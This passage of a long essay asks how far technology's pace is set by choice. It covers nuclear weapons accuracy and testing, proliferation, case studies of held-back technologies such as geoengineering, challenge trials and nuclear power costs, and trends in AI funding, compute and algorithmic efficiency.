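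Belief is not enough, as MacKenzie accepts. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, and they did not.

The military incentive is a harder test of his argument about missiles, because if halving the miss distance is as effective as multiplying the yield by eight, any sensible government might have invested in accuracy, whatever its institutions. But this trade-off matters only to governments that want to destroy hardened targets. A one-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to more than four miles, so against a large city it hardly matters whether a warhead misses by 100 metres or by a kilometre.

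Forces that planned mainly to attack cities invested less in accuracy. The US Navy intended its early submarine missiles largely for that purpose, and it didn't begin a serious effort to make its missiles accurate enough to threaten silos until the 1970s. For decades China kept a small number of fairly inaccurate missiles with warheads of several megatons. The Soviet Union did want to threaten American silos, but its guidance was worse, so it compensated with larger warheads and improved the guidance later.

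MacKenzie is therefore right that accuracy depended on a decision about what to attack, but his argument is less convincing about what followed that decision. Any country that wanted to destroy silos had a strong reason to prefer accuracy, because halving a warhead's miss distance helped as much as an eightfold increase in yield. Both superpowers ended up pursuing accuracy, despite very different political systems. This fits the weaker form of determinism, in which people respond predictably to the conditions they face.

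### Skills that disappear without testing

A decision to stop testing may become hard to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing these weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, like the unwritten skills Nelson describes in good teachers. If designers retire without training successors, a later government would have to recreate much of that knowledge, so people could uninvent nuclear weapons in this limited sense.

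The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the main evidence, which is how long other countries took to copy the first American bombs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they needed four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

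The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shortage of plutonium could explain most of the four-year delay. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that much of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. The first Soviet production reactor started only in 1948, and the test followed in August 1949, soon after there was enough plutonium for a bomb.

Their interviews with American weapons designers are better evidence. By 1995 the laboratories had programs of up to a million lines of code to simulate explosions, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full design experience, and the number was falling quickly.

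The United States stopped testing in 1992. It has since spent many billions of dollars on supercomputers and experiments, including the fusion lasers of the National Ignition Facility, that help scientists maintain old warheads without exploding them. Supporters of the programme say scientists now understand the weapons better than they did when they could test them. The laboratories report to the president every year on whether the arsenal is reliable, and so far they have not said they need to resume testing.

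This is a strong objection to the idea that knowledge simply vanishes, but maintaining an old weapon is different from designing a new one. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes scientists training a new generation to maintain devices that nobody can test. Even replacing the glue in an ageing weapon could make design teams fear it would no longer work.

The laboratories have also lost some manufacturing skills. In the 2000s the government needed more of a secret material known as Fogbank to refurbish a submarine warhead. Workers had last made it in the 1980s, few records remained, and most of the people who knew the process had left. Relearning it delayed the programme by about a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. A rich government can manage such a delay and expense, which suggests that lost skills slow a revival more than they prevent it.

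Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that losing tacit knowledge is only one part of making disarmament last. A country would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions behind its weapons and change what people think the weapons are for. Otherwise, a government that wanted to recover the lost skills would still have the staff, buildings and money to do so.

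### The test ban since 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It cannot have caused the fall in yields, which began decades earlier. The treaty has never come into force because all 44 countries listed in it must ratify it first, and the United States, China, India, Pakistan and several others have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Nuclear testing almost stopped after 1996. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. From then until the end of 2025, the only known nuclear explosions were those of India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

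The restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then told officials to prepare proposals on possible Russian tests. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

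Very high-yield weapons could also return. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to reach coastal cities, and Wellerstein notes speculation that it may carry a very powerful warhead. Because the torpedo is so large, the weight of such a warhead is less of a problem than it was for aircraft and missiles.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

The number of countries with nuclear weapons, another measure of how the technology has advanced, has risen slowly. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. By the end of 2025, nine had them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

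Technical ability explains little about which countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden had an advanced nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s and gave it up. Germany, Japan and Canada have strong nuclear industries but have not built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer, but their governments thought the weapons essential and built them despite sanctions.

Countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden's government doubted that the bomb was worth its cost and could expect some protection from the West. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry as both returned to civilian rule. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Libya gave up its programme in 2003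 in exchange for better relations with the West. Iraq stopped under bombing, sanctions and inspections.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by giving countries some assurance that their neighbours would not build them either. It is hard to say how much it helped, because countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

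The countries that built nuclear weapons later are the best evidence against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton and was probably a partial failure. Its sixth, in 2017, had a yield well over 100 kilotons by most estimates. An isolated country with a small economy acquired the necessary skills through repeated attempts. But it needed to test, which is one reason to think that a lasting test ban would slow newcomers more than countries with decades of test data.

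Restrictions on nuclear weapons have had mixed success, although Barnett and colleagues cite the weapons as a technology whose advantage is too great for restrictions to hold. The restrictions failed with governments that felt seriously threatened and had no reliable protector. Many other governments accepted an ally's protection instead of building their own weapons, and their restraint may last only as long as they trust the ally. In South Korea, which relies on an American promise to defend it, more than 70 percent of people in recent polls said they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

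## Technologies held back for safety or ethical reasons

Most governments that gave up nuclear weapons programmes hoped never to use the weapons. People also hold back technologies that could save money or lives in ordinary use. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that this happens much more often than people suggest when they call technology unstoppable. She was writing for people who feared advanced AI but thought it futile or extreme to try to slow it down.

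### Grace's argument

Grace first argues that people don't build machines nobody wants merely because they can. She thinks an AI that would probably destroy its makers should be as unattractive as any useless gadget. She acknowledges that this argument works only if the people in charge believe the danger is real, so most of her case rests on technologies that do seem valuable.

Grace's examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species paused some of their experiments, then met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for continuing. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace thinks genetically modifying humans would make countries more competitive, but as far as she knows, they have barely pursued it, even without an explicit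 agreement not to.

Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Grace says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. But no company has brought a strep A vaccine to market in the roughly twenty years since the ban ended. The ban probably delayed a vaccine, but scientific difficulties and small expected profits must have been obstacles too.

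She also cites penicillin to show that economic forces can be weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. However, Harold Raistrick, a London biochemist, tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s and gave up because it kept breaking down, so missing knowledge explains part of the delay.

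Grace has since replied to people who say that nobody can prevent progress. She objects to the word "progress" because it implies that every new tool is an improvement. She also asks whether they think that the FDA has no effect on the speed of the drug industry, or that funding cannot speed up a technology. If they only mean that nobody can stop a technology completely, she answers that slowing it down a lot would often be enough.

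The studies of wartime production and medical grants support her view on funding. But a list of technologies that people slowed down doesn't show how often attempts to slow a technology succeed, or how much people gave up by slowing it.

### How AI Impacts chose its cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. It has tried to put figures on what they gave up. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching existing writing, then choose a promising one to study.

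That method will find cases of restraint whether they are common or rare. It suits the project's question of under what conditions people resist a strong incentive, but it can't show how likely the next attempt at restraint is to work. Estimating that would require a list of technologies that people tried to stop, including the ones they failed to stop.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, completed three case studies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises them and names other candidates that nobody there has investigated, such as airships and nuclear explosions used in construction.

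| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

These rough estimates are by the researcher who selected the cases, but not all of them are too high. His figures for nuclear power in the United States alone come to tens of billions of dollars a year when he includes climate damage.

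### Geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of geoengineering is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. In the geoengineering study from AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. He thinks side effects, such as less solar power and possibly slower crop growth, would cost about $100 billion a year or less. He estimates that avoiding most of the damage from global warming would be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

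No single decision-maker could collect those trillions. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build dykes for the same money or less. An oil company might protect its market but could also face a backlash, and the largest ones earn only $10–25 billion a year. The temptation for those able to act alone is therefore between a hundredth and a thousandth of the headline figure.

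Most of the benefit also lies decades ahead, so it is not surprising that no country has started. Scientists avoided even researching it because their colleagues disapproved, and before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

AI Impacts counted two attempts between 2010 and early 2023 to test stratospheric geoengineering outdoors, and neither went ahead. Heninger's explanation is that most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so governments seldom funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. A British team had dropped a balloon test in 2012, though partly because of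 a dispute over a patent application.

Governments won't use the method until somebody has shown that it is safe, but opponents cite the lack of safety evidence as a reason not to allow the experiments that could provide it. The lack of evidence also weakens the estimate of what the world has given up, because Heninger assumes that the method's risks are much smaller than those of continued warming. The experiments were partly meant to test that assumption.

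Restraint may only have delayed research on cooling the climate. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for such research, including small outdoor experiments, and an Israeli-American start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop reflective particles.

### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and can finish in about two months. AI Impacts (2023) describes how ethical concerns have slowed challenge trials.

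In the United States, a review board has to approve research on people. Congress set up this system in 1974 after several scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board may be disgraced for approving a harmful study but is rarely criticized for blocking a useful one, and researchers can't appeal. Heninger therefore expects boards to be too cautious.

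During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people. Opponents replied that ordinary trials were already moving exceptionally fast, so infecting people with a new disease would gain too little. The first Covid-19 challenge trial began in Britain about a year into the pandemic, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

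Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. He assumes that researchers would have finished preparing by July 2020, when the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began. But he also says preparation takes at least eight months, since researchers have to produce the virus to a medical standard and find a safe dose. To be ready by July, they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the disease. If they had started in March 2020 and taken eight months, they would have had results in about January 2021, too late to help with the first vaccines.

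He also considers a much riskier plan, in which volunteers would have caught the virus directly from patients. That might have saved six months, but he calls the estimate very speculative, partly because manufacturers might not have been able to produce the doses any sooner. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an outside estimate of one to eight months.

The number of lives at stake is just as uncertain. If deaths were spread evenly over the pandemic, ending it two months earlier would have saved about 100,000 American lives. Heninger also compares the year before vaccines became widely available with the year after, when about 10,000 fewer Americans died each month. By that measure, having vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 lives. The two estimates differ fivefold, and Heninger thinks both are too low.

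Ethics boards have not stopped challenge trials in general either. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, and a magazine editorial was titled *Human challenge trials have never been more popular* (December 2025). Slow approval can matter a great deal in an emergency, but here it delayed trials rather than preventing them.

### Countries that refused nuclear power

Nuclear power is better evidence because countries with similar technology made different decisions about it. Heninger's study of nuclear power in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares France, which gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, with three countries that held back in different ways.

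Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany also responded to Fukushima by deciding to close its reactors, and shut the last three in April 2023.

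Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants is the clearest example of restraint among Heninger's cases, because the plants already existed and nobody has to guess what building them would have cost. He cites a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, which found that closing about half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage. Air pollution from the replacement power caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion.

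The United States never banned nuclear power. AI Impacts blames increasingly strict safety rules, some of which changed while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. Heninger estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, the saving would be

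800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

The $20 depends partly on the assumption that the United States could build reactors as cheaply as South Korea, at a quarter of the American cost. Even then, nuclear power would cost about the same as natural gas, the main replacement for coal in the United States, so its main benefits over gas would be cleaner air and lower carbon emissions. Whether the United States could have built reactors that cheaply depends on why they became expensive.

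### Comparing construction costs

If nuclear plants inevitably become more expensive, nuclear power stalled in the United States mainly because of cost. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) tested this in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, using costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. They found that costs had risen much faster in the United States than in many other countries and had fallen in some countries and periods, and they concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

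South Korea was their best example. It started by importing large foreign reactors, and a single company designs, builds and runs all its plants. Korean costs fell continuously, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, disputed both the data and the conclusion. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the nuclear utility and were not independently audited. The early American declines came largely from small demonstration reactors, which are little guide to the cost of the much larger plants that followed. The French figures left out €10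 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the builder had finished the plant in a single night. Interest matters more when construction takes longer. If a builder spends money evenly over T years and borrows it at a rate r, interest multiplies the cost of the plant by

(e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

At a 7 percent rate, interest adds about 20 percent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 57 percent to the cost of one that takes twelve. Overnight costs, which exclude interest, therefore understate how much delays hurt the industry, whatever their cause.

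Koomey and colleagues are right that the seven countries don't show nuclear power generally getting cheaper. But the differences in cost trends between countries count against a purely technical explanation. If the technology alone determined the cost, similar reactors would have become more expensive at a similar rate everywhere.

The critics also question how much the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania contributed to the decline of American nuclear power. They accept that it led to stricter rules and longer construction times, but 40 percent of the country's cancelled nuclear projects had ended before the accident. Demand for electricity was already growing less reliably, which made a large plant a riskier investment.

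### Safety rules, productivity and lost experience

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Across 107 plants, costs rose by 115 percent each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. Combining different designs could have hidden some savings from experience, so they examined the four most widely built standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant built was the cheapest.

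They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. Materials, equipment and the labour to install them made up the rest.

The 72 percent includes more than the effect of safety rules. A government database from the time listed several causes of the rise in indirect costs, including new regulations, designers' reactions to them, repeated redesign, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale among workers. Many of these problems began with regulation, but a better-organised industry might have spent less responding to it. For example, finishing the design before starting construction would have avoided some of the rework.

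The team also studied the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explain only part of the increase. Workers also installed material more slowly, and in recent plants their productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had estimated. In *Nuclear Power*, a review of the research, Van Doren considers this slowdown the main problem.

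Lost experience is another possible explanation. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts argues that restrictions and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so the industry learned less about how to build them cheaply. This can't account for the steep rise in costs in the 1970s, when American companies were gaining experience quickly. It is more plausible for recent projects, which builders started after a long break.

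Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were the first that the United States had started and finished since the 1970s. They took 11 years and cost $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*. Another pair, in South Carolina, cost $9 billion before its owners abandoned it in 2017. France began a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, and it first supplied electricity in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the planned cost. Political hostility is a poor explanation for the delay and overrun there, because French governments had supported nuclear power for decades, but France had not started a new reactor in the 16 years before Flamanville.

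China has kept building reactors. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that its nuclear construction costs have fallen since 2000, mostly in the 2000s, when they halved. Chinese companies now finish a reactor in five or six years. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, points to consistent policy and cheap loans for state-owned companies, advantages that a change in American safety rules would not provide. Liu and colleagues recommend stronger regulation and domestic supply chains to other countries, which suggests that strict rules are not the whole problem.

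The evidence from China and South Korea makes a physical or permanent cost limit unlikely. It doesn't support Korzekwa's statement that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive, because his statement attributes nearly the whole increase to one cause. Safety rules contributed a good deal, but so did poor management, low productivity on site and, more recently, a lack of practice. The American case therefore combines restraint with a cost limit, whereas Germany and Italy made a deliberate choice.

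Some governments have begun to reverse those choices. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to decide on applications within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power the same month, and Italy's government has proposed a law to allow it again. Part of the new demand comes from AI data centres, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects to hurrying approvals to supply them. If American regulators approve plants quickly and the plants still cost as much as Vogtle, safety rules will look much less important than their critics believe. The answer will take years, because none of the large reactors planned under the new policies is close to completion.

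### Restraint without a treaty

None of these cases involved a world treaty like the ones that limited nuclear testing. Climate scientists disapproved of geoengineering, and funders stayed away. Ethics boards were slow to approve challenge trials. The obstacles to nuclear power differed by country, from referendums in Italy to expensive delays in the United States. Such measures need far less agreement than a treaty, but most apply in only one country. Scientific disapproval spreads between countries more easily, which may be why geoengineering research was scarce almost everywhere while France and Italy made opposite decisions about reactors.

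In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa says he thinks social norms can be as strong as financial incentives, especially when the law supports them. For example, if Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers, it would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its survival. Scientists have the most influence early, when a field is small and a few respected people can make a subject acceptable or unacceptable. Korzekwa also finds that accidents and scandals influence opinion for decades, although he can't tell how much they change minds and how much they give existing opponents a memorable example.

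Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Most of the benefit of nuclear power would have been better public health, which electricity companies can't sell. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing their vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa is less sure, because people would have wanted it just as much two months later. If he is right, these cases show that societies often miss out on benefits spread over many people. This is a weaker finding than showing that societies can resist a large private profit.

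Heninger argues that it is easier to stop invention than to stop copying, in reply to critics of restraint, who often say that a banned technology will simply move to another country. Most inventors in an industry work in one or a few cities, which took a long time to attract the necessary people and money. When regulation ruins such a centre, another rarely replaces it. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy a design they know will work. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but theirs were less effective, which Heninger attributes to the concentration of the best medical research in the West.

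Nuclear power supports only part of this argument. German engineers developed a reactor fuelled by small balls of graphite and uranium, and Germany closed its last one in 1989. Chinese engineers took up the design, and a plant based on it began commercial operation in 2023. The German decision delayed the technology by about three decades but did not end it. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger's essay setting out his argument, objects that historical analogies don't account for unprecedented change.

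Rivalry was also weak in all three cases. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas, and drug companies could run ordinary trials. Barnett and colleagues could accept all three cases as consistent with their theory, which makes an exception for technologies with substitutes. Restraint was less reliable where governments feared a military rival. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

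AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, and a company that pauses its work, as OpenAI did in 2026, risks losing customers to competitors. Korzekwa adds that AI is no longer a small field in which a few scientists can make a subject taboo, and that a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one updating a search engine. He also worries about how much failure the world could tolerate. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants roughly halves its risk, but if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint that failed in even a few countries might achieve very little.

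## What has set the pace of AI so far

Governments have held back AI research before. Britain and the United States cut its funding in the 1970s because officials doubted it would produce anything useful, not because they feared it.

### The funding cuts of the 1970s

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess research in artificial intelligence. Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI, as the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. His sceptical report came out in 1973, and historians have often blamed it for the slump that followed, the first "AI winter".

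Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible steps. If there are b options at each step, looking n steps ahead means checking

b^n

sequences. With ten options per step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. In a passage quoted by Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

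Donald Michie, who led much of the AI research at Edinburgh, defended the work and asked for more funding so that Britain would have adequate computers, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Edinburgh was pressing to buy the DEC-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used, according to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill 1973 Report*. But Michie's Edinburgh colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill, because he valued AI mainly as a way to understand the brain.

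The decision was not purely technical. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. He also traces the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

In 1969 the US Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, which had been the main backer of American AI, cut back its open-ended projects over the next few years. In 1976 a system at Carnegie Mellon University met the agency's target of understanding speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the agency did not pay for a second programme.

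### Was money or computing power missing?

Neural networks, the method that eventually worked, were not the main subject of Lighthill and Michie's argument. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do some very simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can do them, but a practical way to train such networks became widely known only in 1986. For most of the four decades after 1969, most researchers and funders preferred other methods.

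AlexNet ended this neglect in 2012, when it won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its makers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics chips made for video games. The training took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. At about half a million instructions a second, a DEC-10 would have needed about 30,000 years to do the same work, and the Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, would have needed a century. Even if the council had given Michie everything he asked for, Edinburgh could not have built anything like AlexNet.

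By the late 1990s the obstacle had become funding. In 1996 an American supercomputer built to simulate nuclear weapons passed a trillion operations a second, fast enough in principle to train AlexNet in about a week. It cost around $50 million, while AlexNet's two chips cost about $1,000. A funder who believed in neural networks could probably have brought the breakthrough forward by several years, but would also have had to pay people to collect and label the training photographs, which nobody did on the scale needed until 2009.

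Funding returned in the 1980s, which gives a rough test of whether more money would have sped up progress. Japan began a ten-year programme in 1982, Britain followed with a £350 million programme, and the American military spent about $1 billion over a decade. Most of the AI work relied on hand-written rules and logic. It led to some useful products but no general advance, and funding fell again around 1990. This is what one would expect if the field lacked knowledge and computing power more than money. Lighthill was right that searching faster would not get far, but he was wrong to treat the limit of that method as a limit of the whole field.

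### Spending, chips and algorithms

Since about 2010, AI has had all three things it lacked in 1973. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from developers spending more. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the computing power that a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured figure. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, though this share is approximate because the two estimates cover different periods.

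Better algorithms and data also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a result that took 900 operations one year would take 300 the next. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of running models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many tests into one scale, and their main estimate was higher, at sixfold.

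These estimates are uncertain. Anson Ho, who worked on both the threefold and the sixfold estimates, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, but he thinks anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model might fall 60-fold a year. A commenter on that essay objects that this estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

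Multiplying the growth of compute by the gain in efficiency gives the growth of effective compute. With the threefold estimate it is

5 × 3 = 15-fold a year

If spending stopped rising but chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, it would be

1.49 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year

Test results tend to improve by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor, so these rates are best compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, progress would continue at about 55 percent of its present rate. The higher estimates of efficiency make spending look less important.

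| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute, spending rising | Effective compute, spending flat | Share of growth that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 4.5-fold | 55% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 8.9-fold | 64% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 15-fold | 69% |

### Why the split understates the role of money

The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without growing budgets. But those budgets pay for the researchers who find better algorithms and the computers they need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its products.

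Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this dependence to its extreme. In their model, progress in algorithms comes only from compute spent on experiments, and it gets harder as algorithms improve. When compute grows at a steady rate, the model settles into a pattern in which the length of task that AI can handle grows in proportion:

growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of compute

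If spending stayed flat, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, and progress would continue at about a quarter of its present rate rather than 55 percent. The actual rate would probably fall between those two figures, because researchers also have ideas that need little computing to test.

Some algorithms may also be more useful to developers with larger budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had reported for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested increased efficiency less than tenfold in total.

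Most of the rest, in their account, came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of text the model learns from. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If so, much of the seemingly steady progress in AI methods came from a few ideas that became more useful as computing budgets rose.

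However, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves from fewer than 10^18 operations to 10^23, a factor of 100,000. In 2024, Ho and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in published models and found that they contributed little. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, so scale alone cannot explain the improvement. Better data may be the reason. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, examples written by other models and practice problems that a computer can mark. Such data reduces the need for training compute, but developers spend billions of dollars on it.

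### Measured progress and the supposed wall

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Other reports said a new OpenAI model was disappointing, and some commentators concluded that progress in AI had stalled. Many repeated the claim after GPT-5's lukewarm reception in August 2025.

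Sutskever's narrower claim holds up better than the commentators' conclusion. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct solutions. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since o1's release, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6. The older approach improved more slowly than the new one, but the field as a whole sped up because developers had found another way to use computing power.

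By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AI had also become useful in research. In August 2026 a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half of the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. If METR's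 curve flattens now, the shortage of long tasks may be the cause rather than a stall in AI progress.

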